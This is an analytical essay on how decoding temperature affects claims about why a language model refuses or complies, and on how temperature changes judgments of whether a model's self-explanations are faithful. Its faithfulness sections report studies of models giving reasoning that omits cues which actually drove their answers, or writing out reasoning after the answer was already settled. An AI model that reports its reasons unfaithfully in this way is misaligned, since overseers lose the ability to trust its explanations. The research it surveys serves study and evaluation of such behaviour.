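Developers usually choose a rollout temperature because it makes training work better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for training on programming problems. Lower temperatures made training more stable but led to worse results, apparently because the model explored fewer solutions. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), which describes a system that reads text from images, used T = 0.8 partly because training was meant to penalize replies that ran on until they hit the length limit, and such replies were rare at T = 1. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they give no reason to think the chosen temperature is the one that shows why the model acts as it does.

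Some training has no single temperature:

- *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) proposes sampling replies to each prompt at several temperatures at once.
- In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), the model learns which temperature to use, and its choice varies with the prompt, the position in the text and the stage of training.
- A training program can also sample at one temperature and update the model at another. As *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains, rollouts at any temperature other than 1 come from a different distribution from the model's own. Some programs correct for this by dividing the logits by the same temperature when they update the weights, and others do not.

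T = 1 is still common. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) lists the default settings of several training programs, and most use T = 1 without truncation. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, calls T = 0.7 a common choice. Some models may have used T = 1 at every stage, in which case it would not matter which stage counts.

But reinforcement learning also changes what the probabilities mean. In a model trained only to predict text, a probability of 30% is an estimate that the continuation follows such contexts about 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, whether or not the new probabilities match any real-world frequency.

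*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) shows that post-training can make a model's results much more consistent across repeated attempts. It compares 14 models before and after post-training, the training stages that follow text prediction and often include reinforcement learning. In one test, Gemma-4-31B attempted each of a set of simulated shopping tasks 128 times. The share of tasks it solved in some attempts but not others fell from 87.6% before post-training to 30.0% afterwards. The share it always solved rose from zero to 26.0%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%.

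A consideration has little room to change an outcome rate that is already close to 0% or 100%. The same consideration could therefore have a large effect at T = 1 before post-training and almost none afterwards. Keeling and Street's argument for the training temperature treats the probabilities as estimates, and it is much weaker when rewards have pushed a model's probabilities to the extremes.

### The most common answer

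A tester can run the prompt many times, group replies that give the same answer in different words, and take the most common answer instead of relying on one greedy run. A rounding error at one point where two tokens are nearly tied hardly affects the result. This method can also be more accurate than a greedy run, as it was for Bigelow and colleagues' question about an actress's birthday.

The table compares the three methods on earlier examples. Each cell shows the result without and with the child in the prompt.

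| Example | Greedy output | Refusal rate at T = 1 | Most common answer at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, two tokens | Complies → refuses | 47.5% → 52.5% | Complies → refuses |
| Sparklers, two tokens | Complies → complies | 4.7% → 45.0% | Complies → complies |
| Fireworks, several ways to refuse | Refuses → complies | 55% → 70% | Refuses → refuses |

Taking the most common answer corrects the greedy result in the last row, but in the first two rows it has the same fault as greedy decoding. It makes a five-point effect look like a complete reversal and misses a forty-point effect, because it depends only on whether the rate crosses 50%.

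The most common answer is also unreliable when the model is almost evenly split. If two testers each ran the fireworks prompt with the child 101 times, they would disagree on the most common answer about 43% of the time. With more runs they would agree, but reporting only that answer would still leave out that the model complies almost half the time. Testers who have done the runs already know the refusal rate, so they gain nothing by reducing it to a single answer.

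This method still requires the tester to choose a temperature. In the example with several ways to refuse, when the child is in the prompt, the most common answer is compliance below about T = 0.39 and refusal above it. The tester also has to decide which replies count as the same answer. Keeling and Street raise this problem for yes-or-no questions. A model might output "yes" with a probability of 70% and "probably" with a probability of 12%, and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of confidence. If a model refuses to explain fireworks but names the main ingredients, its reply is just as hard to classify.

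### Do models randomize on purpose?

An even split in a model's answers could be deliberate. In some games, a predictable player loses, so the best strategy is to choose at random with particular probabilities. If a model did this, its strategy would be the whole set of probabilities, and its most common answer would misrepresent that strategy.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether models can do this. In one task, he told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were equal and the three open models had to answer immediately, they chose the letter named in the instruction 66.5%, 75.2% and 81.0% of the time at T = 1. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 immediate answers, at every temperature Foster kept in the study. Letting the models reason first made their choices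 more predictable. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then always chose the more likely letter, even when its stated probability was only two thirds.

Foster also had the models play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. He varied the matching player's prize for one of the two actions, called Top. In theory, the matching player should choose Top half the time regardless of the prize, because the opponent could exploit any other rate. When the prizes were equal, the models chose Top in about half of all replies. But Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, and the models nearly always chose whichever action came first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. When he made the prize for Top much larger, all six models chose it at least 95% of the time.

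An even split across prompts can therefore come from a model that is almost completely predictable on each prompt. Raising the temperature can also produce a misleading split. Foster found that higher temperatures moved choices towards 50%, which is also the correct rate for the matching player. A tester who looked only at that rate might conclude that the model had worked out the right strategy.

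Conversely, an outcome rate near 100% can hide reasoning that gave real weight to the other action. Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning from games with unequal prizes. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the correct mixture and then argued for a single action. When the opponent's correct strategy was to choose Right 75% of the time, some replies gave this higher probability as the reason for choosing Right.

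The models did much better when Foster gave them a tool that returned a random number. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Because the model calls the tool and bases its choice on the number, the split is deliberate, unlike a split produced by the decoder.

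## Should a claim about a model's reasons name the decoding setting?

A claim about why a model produced an output should name the decoding setting, a practice called indexing. For example, "It refused because of the child" is a fair description of the fireworks model under greedy decoding, where mentioning the child decides the answer, but a poor one at T = 1, where mentioning the child raises the refusal rate by five percentage points.

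Some people would object to naming the decoding setting because they think a model's reasons are in its weights and don't depend on the decoder. Others would call an effect a reason only if it holds across many settings, or would deny that models have reasons at all.

### The model and its decoder act together

A model's weights can't produce a refusal without a decoder to pick the tokens. If a refusal is a joint product of the model and decoder, anyone who makes a claim about the reasons for it has to specify which decoder was used.

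Beckers describes a language model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt. Changing the temperature changes the distributions, so different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs". But if two samplers produce the same probabilities by different methods, Beckers treats them as versions of one model. On this account, a claim about a model's reasons should include the temperature, top-p and top-k, but need not include how the software generates random numbers.

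Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make a similar distinction in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They suggest that questions about what a system represents are mainly about the language model, while questions about how it tends to act are mainly about the chatbot, which developers build by sampling from the model. Under this distinction, refusing a request is something the chatbot does.

A theory of moral responsibility supports the same answer. According to Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, people have the control that responsibility requires when an action comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we imagine that the person had a good reason to act differently, keep the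 same kind of mechanism, and ask what would have happened. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. The test asks whether the buyer would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it.

Fischer and Ravizza keep the mechanism fixed because it might otherwise change along with the reason. Suppose a neurosurgeon has secretly fitted a man with a device that will take over if he starts to change his mind. He never does, so the device stays off. We can't learn anything about his actual deliberation from what the device would have done.

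Something similar could happen in a chatbot service. Suppose a company runs the fireworks model at T = 0.1 when a prompt mentions a child and at T = 1 otherwise. The refusal rate is 73.1% with the child and 47.5% without, a difference of 25.6 points. This difference helps predict what users will see, but it combines the effect of mentioning the child with the effect of changing the temperature. To separate them, we keep T = 0.1, the setting that produced the actual reply, and remove only the mention of the child. The refusal rate then falls to 26.9%, a drop of 46.2 points.

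The decoder can reasonably be described as outside the mechanism, only adding noise after the model's computation, when the reply is one token long. In a longer reply it does more than add noise, because the model conditions on the tokens already drawn. An early draw can determine whether the model's reasoning ever mentions the child's safety.

The random draws are closer to noise, because they differ from run to run while the setting stays the same. Fischer and Ravizza also require that a person's responses to reasons form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini explain that it would be baffling if the concertgoer recognized $5 million as too much but not $6 million. In the sparklers example at T = 1, the model refuses 4.7% of the time when the prompt mentions no child, 45.0% when it mentions a ten-year-old and 55.0% when it mentions a four-year-old. Those rates form an understandable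 pattern, but a tester who ran each prompt only once would have a 20% chance of seeing the model refuse for the ten-year-old and comply for the four-year-old. The pattern is reliable only in the outcome rates, and each rate is specific to a decoding setting.

One objection is that if every setting gives a different model, there are far too many models, and a developer who moves the temperature from 0.70 to 0.71 has replaced the model. Beckers also says that the user's parameters, such as temperature, could easily be variables inside a single causal model.

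A tester who attributes a reason to a model needs to report the temperature, whether it helps to identify the model or is one of its inputs, because the effect of mentioning the child depends on it. Tiny changes in temperature are not a problem, because Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed only the *kind* of mechanism. Mentioning the child raises the fireworks refusal rate by 7.1 points at T = 0.70 and 7.0 at T = 0.71, so we can treat the mechanisms at these two temperatures as the same kind.

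It is harder to say how different two decoders must be to count as different kinds. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) accepts that the theory has this difficulty with human mechanisms. Carl Ginet suggested avoiding it by asking about "the agent as he actually was" instead of the mechanism, but Fischer worries that the difficulty would return, because we would still have to say what belongs to that agent. For a language model, we would have to say whether the temperature is part of the model as it actually was.

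### Reasons belong to the weights

The case for leaving out the setting is strongest for a single choice between two tokens. Mentioning the child raises the logit gap in the fireworks example by 0.2 at every temperature, and a researcher with access to the logits can measure this increase without decoding anything. Two services that run the same weights at different temperatures seem to respond to the mention of the child in the same way, but one decoder amplifies the response more.

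The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar kind of reason, a *pro tanto* reason, which counts to some extent even if another reason outweighs it. For example, a joke may be worth telling because it is funny and worth withholding because it will embarrass someone, and both reasons count whichever is stronger. The encyclopedia applies the term to reasons that justify an action, but a logit shift has the same structure. The child counts towards refusal by 0.2, whether or not the model refuses.

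Temperature does not count for or against anything in this way. Like the shop assistant's bad night, it can help to explain a refusal without being a reason to refuse. A claim about a model's reasons can name the temperature without treating it as one of them, just as we can say that a match lit because someone struck it and add that there was oxygen in the room. So indexing does not confuse reasons with background conditions, though someone who locates reasons in the weights might say it does.

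The dispute is connected to a wider one about what an AI system is. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to think of an AI self: the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a system together with its tools and situation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses David Chalmers's arguments against identifying the individual with the model, meaning its architecture and weights. One is that an instance changes during a conversation but the model does not. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. If they are right, an individual's reasons can't be found in the weights alone. The decoder also affects what happens in a conversation, because it picks every token the model contributes.

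In a single choice, a logit shift gives the direction of the effect, and it can rank considerations that start from the same gap, since their order is the same at every temperature. It does not give the size of the change in behaviour, which also depends on the temperature and the starting gap. At T = 1, a shift of 0.2 changes the refusal rate by 5.0 percentage points in the fireworks example, but would change it by only 0.8 points if the gap had started at 3.

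Over a long text, a consideration has many logit shifts, and they can point in different directions. In the earlier example of a reply about fireworks, mentioning a trained supervisor shifts the logit gaps as follows:

| Choice | Shift in the logit gap |
|---|---|
| Opening | 0.40 towards safety advice |
| After safety advice | 2.16 towards dangerous instructions |
| After a list of materials | 0 |

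These three numbers are the same at every temperature. But whether mentioning the supervisor makes a dangerous reply more likely also depends on how often the reply opens in each way, which varies with the decoder. The mention therefore makes dangerous replies rarer at low temperatures and more common at higher ones. A real reply of 500 tokens would have a separate set of shifts at every position. Once the replies with and without the supervisor had diverged, the positions would no longer match.

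A model's weights assign a probability to every complete text, so a researcher could in principle add up the probabilities of all dangerous replies, with and without the supervisor. The totals here are 67% with the supervisor and 54% without, which would make the supervisor a reason for giving dangerous instructions. But these are also the outcome rates at T = 1 without top-p or top-k, so the totals still assume a decoding setting. Keeling and Street's case for the training temperature gives some support to using T = 1, but only for measuring a model's confidence.

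Relying on the number would also lead to a strange conclusion about a service that used greedy decoding, where mentioning the supervisor changes the reply from dangerous to safe. We would have to say that the supervisor was a reason to give dangerous instructions and that the decoder expressed this reason by producing a safe reply. If a decoder can reverse the direction of an effect, it does more than express reasons already in the weights.

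A claim about the logits at one stated position can therefore leave out the decoding setting, but a claim about why the model refused should usually name it.

### Only effects that hold across a range count

People use explanations to predict what a model will do. A user who learns that a model refused a request because it mentioned a child will expect the model to refuse the next time someone mentions one, perhaps in another app that runs it at a different temperature. If the effect came from a near-tie under greedy decoding, that expectation would often be wrong. This is a good argument for calling something a reason only if its effect holds across a range of decoding settings.

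The result depends heavily on the range. Suppose we require a consideration to change the refusal rate by at least 10 points, in the same direction, at every setting in the range. The table gives the smallest effect of mentioning the child in the two earlier examples:

| Range | Fireworks | Sparklers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding to T = 0.3 | 16.5 points | 0 points |
| T = 0.3 to T = 1 | 5.0 points | 33.9 points |

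With the lower range, the child is a reason for refusing to explain fireworks but not sparklers. With the higher range, it is the other way round. If we combine the ranges, the child is not a reason in either case.

Fischer and Ravizza face a similar choice about how regular a person's responses to reasons must be, and they call it a matter of judgment in a passage that Todd and Tognazzini quote. For models, the least arbitrary range of settings is probably the one that people will actually use. A company that offers users a temperature slider could test the slider's whole range. A company that always uses T = 0.7 would have only one setting to test, so the robust claim would become an ordinary claim indexed to that setting.

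The range also has to include the setting that produced the reply. Suppose a prompt has a logit gap of 0.2 in favour of refusal, and mentioning a child raises it to 3. At T = 1, the mention raises the refusal rate from 55.0% to 95.3%, but under greedy decoding the model refuses either way. If we counted the mention as a reason because it has a large effect at most temperatures, we would attribute a greedy refusal to it even though the model would have refused without it.

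Todd and Tognazzini raise a similar problem for Fischer and Ravizza. They imagine Tony, who recognizes everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He generally responds well to reasons, but he cannot recognize the one that matters when he slaps you, so it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the slap. They conclude that responsibility also depends on whether the person could recognize the reason that was actually present.

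Another worry is that requiring robustness excludes real reasons. Suppose a drunk man storms out of a party because of a joke that he would have ignored on most other evenings, when he was sober. The joke was still his reason for leaving. We usually in effect index the claim to the condition, by saying that he left because of the joke and that he was drunk.

The comparison with alcohol is imperfect, because alcohol affects what a person notices and how much it matters to them, while temperature leaves the logits for a given text unchanged. For a single choice, a high temperature is more like an unsteady hand. The comparison with drink or tiredness fits better over a long chain of reasoning, where a high temperature changes which ideas come up and what the model computes from them.

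Fischer discusses another difficult case, from Alfred Mele. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, but he would leave if it were on fire. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, Fred is responsive enough to be morally responsible for staying in, which Mele thinks is too generous. Fischer is willing to distinguish between "spheres of responsiveness", so that responding only to something as extreme as a fire might not be enough for responsibility, but he admits that the borders could be hard to draw.

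For language models, a tester can report the range of temperatures at which an effect holds instead of setting a cutoff for how robust a reason must be. For fireworks, mentioning the child changes the refusal rate by at least 10 points up to about T = 0.5. For sparklers, it does so from about T = 0.1 to well above T = 2. Someone who still wants to reserve the word "reason" for robust effects could call the others "influences". That would do no harm if the tester reported both, but the report would still have to name the decoding settings.

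### Models have no reasons

Keshet argues that language models are not guided by reasons, and his main conclusion is that they cannot be morally responsible. He says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action, regard the action as its own, and have thoughts that are meaningful to the agent itself. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer that reads 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like thermometers in this respect.

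Keshet argues that randomness makes an output unpredictable without making the model its author, even though a sampled model may appear to choose when it answers the same prompt in different ways. This is a good reply to anyone who treats sampling as evidence of free will, but it is not evidence that models lack reasons. Keshet's positive argument does not rely on randomness. He says that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, whether or not the world is deterministic.

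Keshet's argument therefore applies equally to greedy decoding. In one of his examples, a model generates a statement that people ought to keep their promises, later generates a defense of breaking them in another context, and cannot reconcile the two. This can also happen with greedy decoding, because the contexts differ. However, Keshet is wrong that developers use sampling only after training. They also sample replies during reinforcement learning and reward some of them, as with DeepSeek-R1.

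In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) rely more on randomness. If Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends to say. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so their words have no meaning of their own. If they are right, a model's "Sorry" is not a refusal, and it would be odd to ask for the model's reasons for refusing.

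Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this partly by comparing how Sita and a language model choose words. If asked for directions to New York University, Sita might phrase her answer in several ways, all expressing the same beliefs, whereas a model draws from tokens that may lead to quite different claims. They write that whenever the temperature is above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, and that the context cannot explain the difference.

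Greedy decoding removes this inconsistency, apart from rounding errors, and leaves the weights unchanged. At T = 0.01, in a choice between two tokens, a token whose logit leads by only 0.1 is still chosen 99.995% of the time. Randomness that slight seems unlikely to make everything the model writes meaningless if its text is meaningful at T = 0. Fischer similarly holds that people's status as responsible agents should not depend on whether physicists discover that the universe is deterministic.

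One version of the argument still applies under greedy decoding. The weights give some probability to answers that contradict each other, even though the decoder never picks the less likely ones, whereas Sita's possible answers all agree. But this difference may only show that the model is uncertain. If Sita weren't sure which train to recommend, she might name different trains on different days, and her words would still have meaning.

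Hattiangadi and Schoubye have other arguments that apply equally at every temperature. They say that tokens often do not match units of meaning, that a model gives "bat" the same code whether it means the animal or the cricket bat, and that training teaches the model only which tokens tend to follow which. Goldstein and Levinstein provide some material for a reply. A word's code is the same only at the start. The model then updates it in each layer using the surrounding words, so "bat" can end up with a different representation in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

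Training on sequences can also teach a model to represent what the sequences are about. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello came to represent the board. The researchers trained a second program to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that having a mind is separate from producing meaningful words, since someone who reads out French sentences without understanding them still has beliefs and desires.

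None of this shows that a model recognizes anything *as a reason*. *Against Coercion* comes closer, using Fischer and Ravizza's theory. It compares a chatbot trained to be helpful, honest and harmless to someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel and wants an opinion. No fixed rule settles how much of the truth to tell, so the chatbot has to weigh these aims against each other in each case. Keshet would reply that the chatbot is following statistical patterns and does not recognize or evaluate reasons. Both accounts predict much the same outputs, so testing outputs alone is unlikely to show which is right.

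Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether chatbots have beliefs and desires. A crucial question for them is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Stability depends partly on the decoding temperature, so a chatbot could meet this condition at one setting and fail it at another.

If Keshet is right, a model has no motivating reasons, and "it refused because of the child" is misleading if it suggests otherwise. But mentioning the child would still change the refusal rate, by an amount that depends on the temperature, so a claim about what causes refusals still needs to name the decoding setting.

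### Four versions of one claim

Suppose a developer tests the fireworks prompt at T = 1, without top-p or top-k, and reports that the model "refused because of the child". The table rewrites this as a claim about the model's tendency to refuse:

| View | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| The model and its decoder act together | "At T = 1, without top-p or top-k, mentioning the child raised the refusal rate from 47.5% to 52.5%." |
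| Reasons belong to the weights | "Mentioning the child raised the logit of 'Sorry' by 0.2 relative to 'Sure'." |
| Only effects that hold across a range count | "Mentioning the child raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points from greedy decoding to T = 0.3, but not at T = 1, so it was not a reason for refusing at the setting we tested." |
| Models have no reasons | "The model had no reason for refusing. At T = 1, without top-p or top-k, it produced refusals in 52.5% of runs with the child in the prompt and 47.5% without." |

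In this two-token example, the developer can calculate every figure in the table from the two refusal rates at T = 1, which would not be possible for a longer reply.

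## Can a model's explanation of itself be right at one temperature and wrong at another?

Yes, this can happen if the consideration the model cites has a large effect at one temperature and a small effect at the other. If the fireworks model explains that it refused because a ten-year-old will be helping, the explanation is correct under greedy decoding but misleading at T = 1, where the model refuses almost as often without the child.

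Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output. The few studies that compare temperatures suggest that average faithfulness changes little, but a particular explanation could still be judged faithful at one temperature and unfaithful at another.

### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues introduced a common test of faithfulness in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The tester inserts words into a prompt and looks for insertions that change the model's answer. If the model's explanation of the new answer mentions none of the inserted words, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful.

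In an example from Siegel and colleagues, Llama 2 70B had to say how a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage relates to the claim that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted 70 percentage points of probability between the possible answers. The model explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This explanation passes the test, which checks only whether the inserted word appears and not whether the reasoning makes sense.

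A model could also pass the original test every time by repeating the whole prompt as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than unimportant ones. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama 2's explanations failed the original test 24–32% of the time, less often than on the other two sets. But they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered, and the correlation between influence and mention was 0.04 to 0.08, compared with up to 0.41 on another set.

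### How the setting changes the verdict

Suppose the model explains its answers about fireworks and sparklers by discussing the risk of burns, and never mentions the child. The table uses the figures from the earlier two-token examples to show how a tester might judge this omission.

| Prompt | Greedy answer when the child is added | Verdict under greedy decoding | Change in refusal rate at T = 1 | Verdict at T = 1 |
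|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Changes | Unfaithful | 5.0 points | Minor omission |
| Sparklers | Stays the same | No fault found | 40.3 points | Serious omission |

The greedy test rejects the explanation that omits a small influence at T = 1 but accepts the one that omits a large one.

Running the same test once with sampling would be worse, because about half the time, one of two replies to the same fireworks prompt at T = 1 is a refusal and the other isn't. A tester at that temperature has to compare refusal rates instead of single replies.

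A study's scoring method can also hide failures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a score that falls only when an answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. If an edit changed the greedy answer in 5% of cases and the model never mentioned it, the score would still be 95%. The researchers therefore also report how often the explanation mentions the edit when the answer changes.

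### Does average faithfulness depend on temperature?

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested 62 models with 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions. They used greedy decoding to avoid spurious changes, and measured each insertion's influence both by the total change in the answer probabilities and by whether the top answer changed. The two resulting faithfulness scores agreed closely, with one explaining 92% of the variance in the other across models and test conditions.

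This is indirect evidence about temperature. At T = 0 the top answer has all the probability, so the total change in probability is 1 if the top answer changed and 0 otherwise. The researchers were in effect comparing the same measure at T = 1 and T = 0, and the scores followed the same pattern at both.

However, they generated every explanation with greedy decoding and varied only how they measured the answer. When a model explained before answering, they measured the answer probabilities after that single explanation. Sampling would have produced other explanations, some of which might have led to other answers.

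*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) compared faithfulness at three temperatures, using 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, and the reason given in the printed example was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, and the reason given in the printed example was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be compared in this way.

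The researchers sampled ten replies to each question. They called a pair of questions unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. For GPT-4o-mini, 13.1% of pairs were unfaithful at T = 0.3, 13.7% at T = 0.7 and 12.7% at T = 1. This is the most direct evidence that average faithfulness is stable across temperatures, but it covers only one model and does not include greedy decoding.

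The high cut-off may help explain the stability. Suppose each answer about the river came from a single choice between "yes" and "no", and the 200 runs used the study's usual temperature of 0.7. The gap in accuracy would then be 78 points at T = 0.3, 62 at T = 0.7 and 55 at T = 1, so the pair would count as unfaithful at all three. At T = 1.5 the gap would be 46 points and the pair would no longer count as unfaithful, although the model's weights and its bias towards "no" would be the same.

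Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested another kind of explanation. A model answered a question, rewrote it so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the new version. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. To make the answer 25, it changed a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, but the model answered 26, so it had also failed to predict its own answer.

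The researchers ran seven models at T = 0 and T = 0.5 and measured how often a rewritten question produced the target answer. This measure tests whether the models' explanations are true, so the comparison covers faithfulness as well as accuracy. Temperature generally made little difference, except for two Llama models on two of the six question sets.

They report results for the two temperatures separately, so it is unclear whether a rewrite that works at T = 0 would also work at T = 0.5. Testing each rewrite at both temperatures would show whether the same explanation can be right at one and wrong at the other.

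### Studies that checked only accuracy or used mixed settings

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* used a model's internal activity after each reasoning step to estimate whether it had settled on an answer, then checked whether the written text had reached that answer yet. Under greedy decoding, the two matched at an average of 61.9% of steps across nine models. In most of the mismatches, the model seemed to have already settled on its answer but kept writing out reasoning.

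The researchers then sampled three replies to each of 60 problems at T = 0.6, for two combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, T = 0.6 | Problems with the same answer in all three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 66.7% | 60.0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, planning | 95.0% | 97.2% | 93% |

They also compared the length of the reasoning, but did not report how well the text matched the internal activity at T = 0.6. They conclude that their main finding is not an artifact of greedy decoding. The table is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a model can give the same answer every time whether that answer is fixed early or late. On a quarter of the mathematics problems, Llama's three answers were not all the same, so the prompt alone had not fixed the answer before the model began to write.

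Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to produce reasoning that mentions what influenced their answers. They added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and rewarded reasoning that allowed a second model to predict what the first would answer without the cue. On one set of logic questions, the second model detected 87% of cue-influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

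Hase and Potts started with greedy decoding. If a reply was badly formatted, they retried up to ten times, raising the temperature by 0.1 and lowering top-p by 0.02 after each failure. To reduce noise, they took the majority vote of three predictions from the second model and, for some types of question, of three answers from the model in training.

If only one version of a question needed retries, the answers with and without the cue were generated at different temperatures, so a difference between them might not be due to the cue. The reported improvement was measured for this whole procedure, so it does not show how faithful the reasoning would be at a fixed temperature.

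Training that relies mainly on greedy answers could also teach a model explanations that are right only under greedy decoding. It would reward the model for saying that the child made a difference in the fireworks example, and for not mentioning the child's influence in the sparklers example, even though the child raises the refusal rate there by 40 points at T = 1.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

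A model may be unable to name its decoding temperature reliably in an explanation, because the temperature is not one of its inputs. The decoder applies it after the model has computed its logits. Unless someone includes the temperature in the prompt, the model can infer it only from the text it has already written.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) report that when they simply asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it did not have one. In some replies it confused sampling temperature with body temperature.

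They then asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At T = 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and correctly answered low. At T = 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered high.

Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the correct report. They offer the examples to clarify the concept, not to measure accuracy, and note that the model sometimes judged wrongly.

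*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can report that you have a fever, but you have not learned it by introspection. The paper proposes that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

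In one experiment, two GPT and two Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature.

In a second experiment, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a low temperature (T = 0.5 or below) or a high one (T = 1.5 or above). They did no better than chance, and were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a more recent paper on whether models can control their internal states, also concludes from this work that models judge temperature from surface cues available to anyone.

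One sentence may contain too little evidence for even an ideal judge to infer the temperature. In this report's first example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Imagine a judge who knows these logits, sees only the chosen tokens, and initially thinks T = 0.5 and T = 1.5 equally likely. If the true temperature is 1.5, the judge needs about nine such choices on average to favour it by 20 to 1. If only one token in five were this uncertain, that would take about 43 tokens, which is longer than most sentences.

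A model could in principle judge its temperature better from longer text. When it rereads its reply, it recomputes each token's probability, and a high temperature would show up as many unlikely choices. Song and colleagues did not rule this out, because they tested only short sentences and used models from 2024 and 2025.

A company could tell the model its temperature in the prompt. The model could then name the setting in its explanation, but the temperature alone would not show how much the child matters at that setting. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could use tools to examine its own outputs, for example by generating several answers and measuring how similar they are. Similarly, it could run the fireworks prompt many times with and without the child and report both refusal rates. The resulting explanation could be correct, but it would not count as introspection under Song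 and colleagues' definition, because any outsider with the same access could run the same test.

### Could the explanation describe a tendency?

Someone might reply that the model's explanation describes a general tendency rather than its behavior at one temperature. When the model attributes a refusal to the child, the explanation may mean only that the model tends to refuse such requests when they involve children.

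*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models to be consistent with themselves. It proposes checking a model's description of itself against its behaviour on many prompts. For example, if a model says it would refuse one request but not another, a tester can send both to check.

There is also evidence that explanations convey useful information about a model's tendencies. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people and other models a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict that model's answer to a changed version of the question. Both groups predicted more accurately when they also read the model's explanation. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predicting model and 15 for a stronger one.

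But a tendency also depends on the decoding setting. Pres and colleagues define consistency as an average over outputs sampled from the model's own probabilities, which means sampling at T = 1 without top-p or top-k. The average could be different at another temperature.

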